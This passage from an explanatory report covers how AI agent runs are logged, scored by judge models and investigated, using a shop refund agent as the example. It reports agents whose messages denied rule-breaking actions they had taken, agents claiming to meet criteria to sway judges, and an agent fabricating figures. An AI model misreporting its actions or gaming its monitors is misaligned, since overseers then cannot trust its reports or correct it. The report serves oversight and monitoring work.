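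Agent traces make this worse because they repeat earlier messages. If the customer had included her password in the first message of the kettle run, the shop would have sent it to the model in all four calls, and the trace would contain four copies. Deleting the original message from the chat history would leave those copies in place.

Removing names doesn't necessarily make a log anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite research on how timestamps and details of an agent's activities could help an outsider identify its user. A trace with no name in it might still show that someone bought a particular coffee machine at 9:14 on a Tuesday and asked for a refund two days later. A colleague or relative might recognise the buyer from that.

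The shop has a strong reason to record content, but less reason to keep all of it for every run or to let every engineer read it. For most runs, the item, amount, policy version and result of the refund call would be enough to settle a dispute. The full conversation is useful mainly for finding out why the agent made its choice.

### Redaction and restricted access

Redaction means removing or replacing sensitive text before storing or displaying it. Every form of redaction makes some investigations harder, and so does restricting access to the record.

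| Method | Example | What it costs an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Remove chosen fields | Delete the address from every order lookup | Can't check whether the agent used the right address |
| Replace recognisable patterns | Turn every long number into "[NUMBER]" | Can't tell the kettle's order from the coffee machine's |
| Use consistent code names | Call the same customer "C-1047" in every trace | Needs the key to match the trace with the ledger |
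| Store content separately | Let all engineers see timings, but only two people open messages | Has to wait for access, and may not know which traces to request |
| Delete content early | Keep messages for 30 days and the list of steps for a year | Can't find the reason for an older mistake |

Removing chosen fields works well when the sensitive data is in a known place, such as a field called "address" in a tool result. Free text is harder to redact. A pattern can match a card number because it has a regular format, but it will miss "my password is my dog's name and the year we got her". Language models can catch more of these cases, but they also make mistakes, and if another company hosts the model, the shop has to send that company the sensitive text.

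Rao and colleagues cite a study of chatbot conversations in which tools for detecting personal information mostly missed the sensitive content in sexually explicit storytelling. Those tools look for details that identify a person, but a message can be very private without containing any.

Redacting text before it leaves the agent's machine is safest, because no other system receives the original. But anything removed there by mistake is lost for good, such as a week of order numbers deleted by a faulty pattern. If text is redacted only when it is displayed, an authorised investigator can still see the original, but so can anyone who breaks into the data store.

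Restricting access avoids that loss of information but slows investigations. The shop could require a second person's approval before anyone opens a conversation. It should also log who opened which conversation, because employees may be tempted to look up people they know. This arrangement works for a complaint about a known order but is less suitable for finding new problems, which often requires reading many ordinary conversations.

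Deletion can also conflict with the measures that protect a log from tampering. If a customer asks the shop to erase her messages, append-only storage may not allow it, and removing text from a hash chain breaks the chain. One solution is to put only a hash of each message in the chain and keep the message elsewhere, so the shop can delete the message without breaking the chain. The shop should add a long random value to each message before hashing it, and store and delete the two together. Otherwise someone could recover a short message, such as a phone number, by hashing every possible number until one matched.

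### The log store as a target

An observability tool may hold data from dozens of systems, so a break-in can expose more than a break-in to any one of them. An attacker who gets into the shop's log store might be able to search through orders, private messages and passwords for other systems, while the order database would expose only orders.

Observability products can have security flaws. In December 2021, Grafana Labs released a fix for one in its dashboard software, Grafana (CVE-2021-43798). Anyone who could reach an affected server over the network could read files on it without logging in. Those files could include Grafana's settings, which may contain passwords for other systems.

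The shop can limit the damage by not storing passwords, deleting content it no longer needs, and keeping the log store off the public internet. If a working password turns up in a trace, the shop should delete the trace and also change the password, because someone may already have copied it.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act sets duties for companies according to how risky their AI systems are. Its logging rules apply to "high-risk" systems. The National Law Review lists AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among these. A shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants could well be.

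Three articles deal with logs:

- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. As the European Commission's *Article 12* sets out, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes, and to monitoring the system in use.
- Article 19 applies to providers, the companies that develop such a system or put it on the market under their own name. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*.
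- Article 26 applies the same minimum to deployers, the organisations that use the system. The text in the European Commission's *Article 26* also requires them to monitor how it operates and to report serious incidents.

Providers and deployers only have to keep the logs under their control. They must keep them for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions covered by EU rules on internal governance keep these logs as part of the records those rules already require.

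Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets detailed minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article is fairly general and doesn't specify prompts, tool inputs or model versions. It also doesn't mention hash chains or append-only storage, so a company could meet its wording with a log that an administrator can edit.

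None of the three articles mentions sampling. A deployer that generates complete logs and deletes 95% of them the same day would have trouble showing that it met the six-month minimum. With head sampling, most of the detailed logs are never created, so the system may not record the events that Article 12 requires. A short record of every run, with full traces for some, would be easier to defend than records of only a random 5% of runs.

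These duties were due to begin for many high-risk systems on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI covered by Annex I, which deals with regulated products such as medical devices and machinery. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the EU amended the Act because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

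Companies may need the extra time. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written before the postponement, argues that most mid-sized companies have a record-keeping policy but often can't prove that it covers a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve that system's logs.

### Voluntary guidance in the United States

NIST's work on monitoring creates no comparable duty. Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops and 87 papers to describe what makes monitoring difficult. They report repeated calls for standards but don't set a minimum retention period or require a log format.

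More specific advice followed on October 16, 2026, when NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published ten practices for handling incidents with highly capable agents. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate such agents, though they can also apply to deployers.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies recommend a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. They also advise operators to preserve the affected systems as far as an investigation requires, and to check that monitoring and logging work before restarting an agent. AgentTrace instead lets the agent continue when logging fails. As a compromise, the shop could let the refund agent answer questions but not issue refunds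 during a logging failure.

NIST may later add to its general guidance on managing logs. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency plans to examine how logging should change for AI, including what counts as forensic evidence. Such evidence matters more because rerunning an agent may not reproduce the failure. This problem also came up at a NIST workshop in May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

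## How recorded runs are scored and turned into alerts

A wrong refund goes unnoticed until someone examines the record, even if the record is complete and well protected. At a smaller shop whose refund agent handles 100,000 runs a month, spending five minutes reading each transcript would take more than 8,300 hours, which is full-time work for about 50 people. The alternative is online evaluation, where production runs are scored automatically, either during the run or soon after.

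### From a trace to an alert

The shop could set up online evaluation like this:

1. Select runs. Score every run that called the refund tool, and a random 5% of the others.
2. Apply fixed rules. Ordinary code checks each trace for specific warning signs, such as a refund larger than the price of the item.
3. Apply a judge model, which grades the transcript against a written standard.
4. Combine the results into one score.
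5. Compare that score with a threshold, and raise an alert if the run is on the wrong side of it.
6. Send the case to a person, together with the trace.

Fixed rules work well for spending limits, forbidden tools and repeated calls. A rule against calling the refund tool twice for the same order would have flagged the kettle run, in which the agent retried the refund after a timeout. These rules need almost no compute and always give the same result for the same trace. Langfuse offers similar checks for required fields and keywords.

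The limits have to fit the agent. Spring AI Community's *Agentic Chat* says that a loop depth above 5 in steady use usually means a misconfigured agent, but a coding agent may make 200 model calls in a normal run.

Rules work less well on free text. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) searched transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find out how often models had refused to carry out cybersecurity tests. The search found a few refusals, but when they read some of the transcripts, they found clear refusals that used none of those words.

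A judge model can handle varied wording, but it needs a precise standard. By asking "Was this a good response?", the shop leaves the criteria to the judge. A better instruction would be: "Mark a violation if the item in the refund call is not the item the customer described as broken. Quote the customer's words and the tool call." The quotations help a reviewer check the verdict quickly.

The judge also has to read the tool calls, because the agent's final message may be false. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested agents on banking rules and used two judge models to compare what the agents said with what they had done. In 26.1% of the 287 episodes in which an agent broke a rule, both judges found that the agent's message denied the action it had carried out. A judge that read only the messages could easily have passed those runs.

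Averaging is a poor way to combine scores because it can hide a failure. If the coffee machine run scores 1 for politeness, 1 for following the returns policy and 0 for choosing the right item, its average is 0.67, which may look acceptable. The shop should raise an alert if a run fails any check for serious mistakes.

### Online evaluation in Weave

Weave now offers online evaluation through a feature called signals, which is in public preview. According to Weights & Biases' *Monitor your agents with signals*, a team first chooses to score turns with either a rating from 0 to 1 or a set of up to ten tags. It can filter which turns are scored, for example by agent or tool name. It then edits a starter prompt, picks the judge model and sets the share of turns to score. For the refund agent, the team could select turns that used the refund tool, write its own standard for whether the agent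 chose the right item, and score every matching turn.

Signals score one turn at a time. If the customer names the kettle on Monday and the agent refunds the coffee machine on Tuesday, the judge needs the earlier messages in its input to detect the mistake. The signals page also shows only turns that matched at least one tag, so an empty page could mean that nothing was wrong or that the scorer had failed. An engineer has to check the scorer's traces to tell which.

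An older method offers similar choices, but Weights & Biases' *Set up custom monitors* no longer recommends it for new projects. The page calls the preset scorers "proven classifiers" without giving their error rates.

A team turns scores into alerts by creating an automation. Weights & Biases' *Set up automations* describes how to choose a metric, a threshold, a time window and how to combine the scores in that window. When the result crosses the threshold, Weave sends a Slack message or calls another program. A graph shows in advance when the threshold would trigger an alert.

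One wrong refund will barely change the average of a day's ratings. If a single very low rating should be able to trigger an alert, the team can use the minimum instead.

### Scoring afterwards and stopping an action

Unlike guardrails, the monitors described so far are passive, so they can't stop a refund. Weights & Biases explains that guardrails need changes to the application's code because the application has to wait for the result and act on it. Weave stores guardrail scores too, so a guardrail also works as a monitor.

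Grafana's *Set up guards* describes checks that run before a model call and return "allow" or "deny". They can use the same kinds of evaluator as Grafana's passive scoring, including judge models, so the two often differ only in when the check runs and whether the agent has to wait for it.

For the refund agent, the check has to run after the model generates a refund request and before the payment processor receives it. A check on the final message to the customer would run too late to stop the payment.

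False alarms also do more harm when a check can block an action. A passive judge that wrongly flags a good refund wastes five minutes of an employee's time, but a guardrail that makes the same mistake stops the customer from getting her money. The guardrail also adds to the customer's wait, and Weights & Biases advises keeping guardrails simple and fast. The shop could therefore block refunds that break a clear rule, hold unusually large ones for a person to approve, and have the judge model score the rest afterwards.

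### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose 100 of the shop's 100,000 monthly runs contain an improper action. The judge catches 90% of those runs and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones.

- Real alerts: 100 × 0.90 = 90.
- False alerts: 99,900 × 0.02 = 1,998.
- Total: 90 + 1,998 = 2,088.
- Precision, the share of alerts that point to a real problem: 90 / 2,088 = 4.3%.

The judge classifies nearly 98% of runs correctly, but staff would still read about 23 alerts for every real problem. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them would take 174 hours a month, roughly one full-time job.

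The team can raise the threshold so that an alert requires a higher confidence score from the judge. The next table uses invented figures for the same 100,000 runs.

| Threshold | Bad runs caught | Good runs wrongly flagged | Alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 of 100 | 9,990 (10%) | 10,089 | 1.0% |
| Medium | 90 of 100 | 1,998 (2%) | 2,088 | 4.3% |
| High | 60 of 100 | 100 (0.1%) | 160 | 37.5% |

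The right choice depends on how much harm a missed case could do. It isn't worth paying someone to read thousands of false alerts to catch a few more improper refunds that lose the shop $30 each, but it may well be worth it to catch a few more improper actions that could endanger a patient.

Scoring only the runs that could contain an improper action can improve precision without missing more bad runs. If all 100 improper actions are refunds, and only 20,000 runs include a refund, the shop can have the judge score just those runs. At the medium threshold, the judge would still catch 90 of the bad runs but wrongly flag only 398 good ones. Precision would rise to 18.4%, and reviewing the 488 alerts would take about 41 hours.

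### What a sample can miss

Weights & Biases suggests scoring only a sample of calls to save money. This works well for common problems but can miss rare ones. If ten runs in a month contain a particular fault and a team scores a random 5% of runs, the chance that it scores none of the ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

Judging every run may be affordable. At the invented prices used for the kettle run, a judge that reads 2,500 tokens and writes 100 would cost $0.006 per run, or $600 for 100,000 runs. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a pilot in which small judge models on a company's own machines could score every run of an agent that diagnoses faults on a cloud platform. The agent completes hundreds of runs a day, each with several dozen steps. Nobody had labelled those steps as right or wrong, so although the pilot shows that scoring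 every run is practical, it doesn't show whether the scores are accurate.

A random sample can put an upper limit on how common a problem is. If 0.1% of runs were bad, the chance of finding none among 3,000 randomly chosen runs would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. So if the shop correctly judges 3,000 random runs and finds no bad ones, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of runs are bad. That limit still allows for about 100 improper actions in 100,000 runs.

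The bound rises if the judge misses bad runs, doubling to 0.2% if it catches only half of them. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) made this adjustment in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* when they planned how many transcripts to check. They calculated that ruling out a violation rate of 5% or more would take about 75 clean transcripts graded by people, assuming people catch 80% of violations, or about 120 graded by automatic scanners, assuming scanners catch 50%.

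Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling rare but important categories at a higher rate, as the shop does by scoring every refund. As with tail sampling, the shop would then have to weight the results to estimate an overall rate.

### Dashboards and changes in average behaviour

A dashboard summarises many runs at once. Weights & Biases' *View agent activity* describes one that shows total cost, tokens, conversations and error rate, and charts them over time. The page for comparing agents adds each agent's average delay and number of versions. These figures, together with customer ratings, can indicate several kinds of problems.

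| Measure | What a rise or fall may indicate | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per run | Loops, longer prompts or a new model | A wrong refund, which costs as much to process as a right one |
| Delay | A slow tool or repeated attempts | A fast but wrong action |
| Error rate | A broken tool or a badly formatted request | Improper actions that succeed |
| User feedback | Confusing or unhelpful replies | Mistakes that customers don't notice or don't mind |

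User feedback is particularly hard to interpret because many customers never leave a rating, and those who do may rate the agent highly even when it makes a mistake, such as paying them $250 for a $40 kettle.

To detect a change in average behaviour, the shop needs to know how much its figures normally vary. It would expect the judge described above to flag about 70 of each day's 3,333 runs. The standard deviation, a measure of random variation, would be about 8, so the daily number would usually fall between 53 and 86.

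If a faulty release raised the rate of improper actions from 0.1% to 1%, the judge would flag about 96 runs a day. That is more than three standard deviations above normal, and the shop would probably notice it on the first day. If the rate only doubled, to 0.2%, the judge would flag about 73 runs a day, which is within normal daily variation. Even over a month, it would flag 2,176 runs instead of the usual 2,088, a difference of only about two standard deviations. By then the agent would have carried out 100 extra improper actions.

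In Langfuse, a team can set an alert on the share of runs that a judge flags, because the average of a yes/no score is the share of runs with a "yes". For experiment runs, Weights & Biases can trigger an automation when a result is a chosen number of standard deviations from the mean.

An average can be unusual because the requests have changed, even if the agent hasn't. After Christmas, for example, more customers ask for refunds, many of them for gifts that someone else bought. The shop should compare similar requests before and after a release, or run the old and new versions side by side for a few days.

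### How well judges agree with people

When violations are rare, a judge can agree with human labels on most runs and still miss most of the violations. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a committee of three models (Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3) checked 30 runs from the ClawsBench test set. The committee agreed with the human labels on 24 runs (80%) but found only one of the five labeled violations. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with the labels on 25 runs.

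Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what would be expected by chance, given how often each side flags a violation. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Here the observed agreement was 80% and the expected agreement was 76.7%, so kappa was (0.80 − 0.767) / (1 − 0.767), or about 0.14.

LLM judges do much better when they only have to decide whether an agent completed its task. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 runs by agents operating phone apps. Two to four people labelled each run as a success or a failure, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences. The researchers then tested six judging methods with five models each. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. A simple method that gave the model the actions and a selection of screenshots did as well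 or nearly as well as more elaborate ones.

Two smaller comparisons gave similar results. In *EVIDENT* (2026), three judges agreed with people on 88% to 92% of 126 runs, with kappas of 0.82 to 0.87. They rarely disagreed about whether the agent had completed the task and disagreed more often about whether it had found the right evidence. In *iPrefBench* (2026), people checked 100 runs against separate written criteria, and the judge agreed with them on 95.7% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.89.

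Whether a judge can recognise a broken rule matters more for monitoring the refund agent. *PROBE* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts on four policies with those of two people who helped write the paper. The judge flagged 77% of the cases as violations, while the people flagged 20%. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested a judge on 855 pairs of requests and answers from agents with a long-term memory. The next table shows how these judges and the ClawsBench committee performed. The percentages for *PROBE* and ClawsBench are calculated from the published counts.

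| What the judge looked for | Cases | Violations caught | Good cases wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four policies, *PROBE* | 207 | 90% | 73% | 24% |
| Breaches of confidentiality, *Remembering More, Risking More* | 855 | 98% | 12% | 39% |
| Unauthorised actions, *Remembering More, Risking More* | 855 | 86% | 3.3% | 68% |
| Policy violations on ClawsBench, *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* | 30 | 20% | 8% | 33% |

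None of these judges had a false-alarm rate as low as the 2% assumed for the shop. Their precision would be much lower in live traffic with fewer violations. About 7% of the cases in the confidentiality test were real breaches. If only 0.1% of the shop's runs contained real breaches, the same judge would raise about 12,000 alerts a month, and fewer than 1% of them would be correct. Routine refunds may be easier to judge than these test cases, but the shop would have to measure that.

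Judge models seem to do better on narrow questions. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three people labelled each of 200 cases involving coding agents. Judge models agreed well with them on specific questions, such as whether the agent had read certain files. The models had more trouble deciding whether the agent had followed its instructions, because this required tracking every action in a long log. Grading each step separately doesn't always help, though. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a judge that did this agreed less well with people than one that read the whole run, mainly because the step-by-step judge was more lenient.

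An imperfect judge can still be useful. Mohl and colleagues built scanners to look for four kinds of flaw in tests of AI agents, such as a broken tool or an answer the agent could find by accident. The scanners found real flaws in five widely used benchmarks, including some that people would probably not have found by reading randomly chosen transcripts. The scanners also missed some flaws, and their performance varied considerably between benchmarks, kinds of flaw and models.

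### Biases and changes in the judge

Researchers have found several consistent biases in judge models. When comparing two answers, a judge may favour the longer one or the one in a certain position. It may also favour text from its own model family, though evidence of this bias in scoring agents is still limited. In *iOSWorld*, when the agent was a GPT model, a Gemini judge agreed with people slightly more than a GPT judge did, but people had checked only 32 of those runs.

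Judges also differ in how strict they are. Wang, Gu and colleagues looked at the cases that almost every judging method got wrong. In these cases, judges built on one model mostly marked successful runs as failures, while judges built on another mostly marked failures as successes. At the refund shop, the first kind of judge would produce too many alerts and the second would miss bad refunds.

The agent can also influence the judge by claiming to have met the criteria, as in the *OPD Before RL* experiments. The shop can reduce this risk by telling the judge to base its verdict on tool calls and their results, and to treat the agent's statements only as claims.

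A change to the judge can look like a change in the agent. Suppose the provider updates the judge model and its false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 3%. The shop would get 3,087 alerts a month instead of 2,088, even if the agent's behavior hadn't changed. In Wang, Gu and colleagues' tests, replacing the model but keeping the judging method could change accuracy by more than 10 percentage points.

The shop can use a fixed version of the judge and record that version with every score. It should also keep a set of transcripts that people have labelled, and have the judge rescore them whenever the model or the written standard changes. On 500 good runs, for example, the old judge might flag 10 and the new one 15. The team can then read the runs where the two judges disagree and decide which is right.

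Human labels also let the team correct the judge's estimate of how common violations are. If the judge catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 2% of good ones, the formula is:

true rate = (share flagged − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02)

With 2,088 flagged runs out of 100,000, this gives (0.02088 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 0.1%, which is correct. But if the false-alarm rate were really 1.9%, the same 2,088 alerts would mean a true violation rate of about 0.2%. People would have to label about 75,000 good runs to measure the false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points. A judge is therefore much more useful for finding rare violations than for counting them.

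### Do judges share the agent's blind spots?

When one language model judges another's output, it may make the same mistakes, because the two may have learned from similar data. If the agent misreads "the machine I bought for my kitchen" as the coffee machine when the customer meant the kettle, the judge may misread it too.

Adding judges helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each question had labels from 100 people. The judges made so many of the same mistakes that together they provided only as much information as about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who all agreed would almost always have been right.

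The figure of 2.2 comes from a standard formula, in which n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For Kohli's panel, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Kohli also found that the best single judge did about as well as, or better than, the whole panel.

Judge models from different companies also tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges on pairs of answers in which people had preferred one. On one dataset, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the preferred answer 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

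Such correlations can make a second judge much less useful. Suppose the shop sends its 488 refund alerts to another judge with the same error rates. If the two judges' errors were independent, the second would keep 81 of the 90 real alerts and only 8 of the 398 false ones, for a precision of 91%. If the second judge instead kept half of the false alerts, precision would be about 31%, even if it also kept all 90 real ones.

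An often suggested remedy is to combine different kinds of judge with fixed rules and human audits. Some evidence supports mixing judges. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and the mixed group was the most accurate tested on one dataset. But extra independence doesn't help much if the added judges are often wrong. On the other dataset, GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3% accuracy, compared with 91.5% for the mixed group.

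Neither Kohli nor Hossain and colleagues tested judges on agent transcripts, where the exact correlations may differ. The ClawsBench result suggests that the problem also occurs there, because its committee of models from three companies missed four of the five violations. This is weak evidence, though, since it comes from only 30 runs.

The case for fixed rules is stronger, because a rule doesn't interpret language. Comparing two numbers will catch a refund that exceeds the item's price, however the agent and the judge understood the request. Evidence from outside the agent helps for a similar reason, as King and colleagues' tests with system calls showed. But no rule can determine which machine the customer meant, so the agent and the judge can still make the same mistake in cases like that.

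Human audits are the most direct remedy, since people found the errors in *PROBE* and on ClawsBench. Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small set of trusted labels to estimate each judge's accuracy and find shared mistakes. But people make mistakes too, and the two human annotators on ClawsBench initially agreed on 27 of 30 runs, with a kappa of only 0.52.

### Sending cases to a person

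Some systems use disagreement between models to decide which steps need human review. *AgentSim* (2026), a platform for producing example agent runs, prompts several models for the next action and sends the step to a reviewer if too many of them disagree. With three models, its threshold of 0.4 means that a two-to-one split goes ahead without review and only a three-way split is sent to a reviewer. This saves reviewers' time, but it never sends them a mistake that all the models share. The shop should therefore also send reviewers some runs on which its judges agree.

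Auditing a random sample of unflagged runs rarely finds missed violations when they are this uncommon. In the shop's example, about 98,000 runs a month receive no flag, and ten of them are bad. If a person reads 300 of these at random, the chance of finding at least one bad run is about 3%. It would be more efficient for the shop to put 50 known wrong refunds through the scoring system in a test environment and count how many the judge flags. Mohl and colleagues similarly made artificial violations because their natural transcripts contained too few clear ones to develop the scanners with.

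To decide whether the action was improper and whether somebody needs to reverse it, the reviewer needs the customer's request, the tool calls and the relevant policy. The reviewer can look for the step that caused the mistake later.

Seeing the judge's explanation first can save reviewers time, but it may also influence them. When Mohl and colleagues graded their 742 test transcripts, the human reviewers could see the scanners' reports. This helped them find flaws they might otherwise have missed, but it may have made the scanners look more accurate than they were. The shop could hide the judge's verdict in a small share of cases and check whether reviewers reach the same decisions without it.

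Reviewers who find 22 false alarms for every real problem may start dismissing alerts without reading them properly. Weights & Biases recommends limiting how often automations trigger and sending alerts of different severity to different channels. A $2,000 refund might go to the manager on duty within minutes, while doubtful $15 refunds wait for a weekly review. Weave lets a reviewer add the messages from a flagged conversation to a dataset, so the coffee machine case can become a test for the next version of the agent and for the judge.

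## How investigators work out why an agent acted

A reviewer has confirmed that the refund agent paid a customer $250 for a coffee machine when her kettle had arrived broken. To prevent a repeat, the shop has to find out which step went wrong, what the agent's reasoning text contains, and what caused the choice. These questions need different kinds of evidence. The trace may show where the agent picked the wrong order, and the text beside that step may include a reason. But the cause may be something missing from the text, such as the sequence in which the lookup tool listed the orders.

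### How people label the errors in a trace

Suppose the trace of the coffee machine run contains these steps:

1. The lookup tool lists two orders, the coffee machine first and the kettle second.
2. The model writes that the broken item is the first order.
3. The policy tool confirms that the first order qualifies for a refund.
4. The refund tool pays $250.
5. The agent tells the customer that it has refunded her kettle.

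One way to label this run is to mark every error in it. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had annotators record the span where each error occurred, its category, the evidence for it, a description and its impact (low, medium or high). The categories cover reasoning errors, planning and coordination errors, and technical faults such as a refused connection. Step 2 would count as misreading a tool's output, and step 5 would get a separate label because the message is false.

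Other researchers look for one decisive step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. For example, if correcting either step 2 or step 4 would have saved a run, step 2 is the decisive one. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead marks the first mistake, and counts a decision as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time. By that definition, an agent that followed an outdated policy document would not have made a mistake if it had no evidence that the document was outdated.

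Wang and colleagues argue in their 2025 survey of AgentOps that the decisive-step definition is too narrow. It leaves out faults that precede the run, such as a badly written system prompt, and it can't apply to a run that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. In the shop example, if someone deleted the instruction to check which item broke, the run went wrong at step 2, but the prompt needs fixing.

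Labelling is slow, and careful people disagree. Each TRAIL trace took 30 to 40 minutes to label. Rahman and colleagues' annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 on which step held the first mistake, which is good but not full agreement. Naming the type of mistake is harder. Two judge models sorting the same mistakes reached a kappa of 0.66 for ten broad categories, but only 0.30 for the 88 detailed ones.

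*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) found inconsistent labels in TRAIL. In one trace, an agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with malformed inputs. The annotators marked the tool call as the error for two of the steps, but for the next two they marked the model call that had produced the bad inputs. A program that consistently labelled the model call as the error would be marked wrong on two of these four steps.

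### TRAIL and Who&When in 2025

TRAIL contains 148 traces with 841 labelled errors. Of the traces, 117 come from agents answering research questions in the GAIA benchmark, and 31 come from an agent repairing software in SWE-bench Lite. A model must read each trace and list its errors, and the strictest score requires both the right span and the right category. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the original tests, scored 18.3% on the research traces and 5.0% on the software traces.

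The length of the traces was part of the difficulty. The software traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens, and three of the eight models that Deshpande and colleagues tested couldn't process them. Scores also tended to fall as traces got longer.

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 labelled failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. The task is to name the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. The best method in the original paper named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time.

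### Results from 2026

Published scores have risen substantially since these two benchmarks appeared, but the newer benchmark, Traverse, shows that much remains unsolved. Rahman and colleagues built it from long runs in software engineering, computer use and science.

| Benchmark | What the method must find | Best score in the original 2025 paper | Score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIL, research traces | Span and category of errors | 18.3% | 61.6% |
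| TRAIL, software traces | Span and category of errors | 5.0% | 63.8% |
| Who&When, hand-built systems | Exact decisive step | 14.2% for the whole benchmark | 32.8% |
| Who&When, automatically generated systems | Exact decisive step | 14.2% for the whole benchmark | 50.0% |
| Traverse, software engineering | Exact first mistake | Introduced in 2026 | 26.8% |
| Traverse, computer use | Exact first mistake | Introduced in 2026 | 32.3% |

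The 2026 TRAIL scores come from Madvil and colleagues, who work for Deepchecks, a company that sells evaluation software. Their method judges each span separately with a short prompt, then judges the agent's overall behaviour. In one trace, an agent made up two airflow figures it was supposed to find in a video. The span-by-span checks caught a malformed tool call that the overall checks missed, while the overall checks caught the poor search and the pointless repeated calls. AgentCompass, a multi-stage system from 2025, scored 23.9% and 5.1% on the two parts of TRAIL. GPT-5.4 scored 14.6% and 1.4% when given whole traces, and 61.6% and 63.8% with Madvil and colleagues' method.

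That is a large gain from the same model, but two teams describe the TRAIL score differently. Madvil and colleagues describe it as the share of flagged errors that match a label. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, describe it as the share of labelled errors that a method recovers. If a trace has ten errors and a tool flags three spans, two of them correctly, it misses eight errors but scores 67% by the first description and 20% by the second. The second team's system, Sauron, beat TRAIL's original judge and another recent one on all three of the benchmark's measures, but its results aren't comparable with those of Madvil and colleagues.

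Sauron's design is useful to investigators regardless of its score. One model searches the trace and proposes claims, and a separate check compares each claim with the source it cites before any verdict can rely on it. In one example, a saved report gave the user's Amazon spending as $1,147, while the account data in the trace gave $1,832.48. The verdict comes with a list of evidence, so a person can confirm the mismatch by comparing those two numbers instead of reading the whole run.

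*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports the Who&When scores. Its method starts at the visible failure and works backwards, tracing where each step got its inputs. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. It then picks at most four candidate steps and asks a model whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure. In 2025, a method called GraphTracer had already reached 28.0% on the hand-built systems and 44.4% on the automatically generated ones, so much of the rise since the original paper happened in 2025.

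Small differences on this benchmark mean little. The part with hand-built systems has only 58 runs, so the 3.45-percentage-point lead of Liao and colleagues' method over the previous best amounts to two runs. Reported scores for the same method also vary widely. A simple method that reads a run one step at a time scored 6.9% on those 58 runs in Liao and colleagues' comparison but 24.1% in *DAAF* (2026), whose own method scored 25.9%.

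Methods also transfer badly to new kinds of agent. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that CHIEF, which held the previous record on Who&When, found the critical step in only 2.32% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long software tasks. The best method in that comparison averaged 34.11% across several kinds of task. *RecordRoute* (2026) trained a model to find errors, and it reached 82% on benchmarks outside its training data. On agent frameworks outside its training data, it scored 49.0% overall, slightly below the 49.4% that always guessing the last step would have scored.

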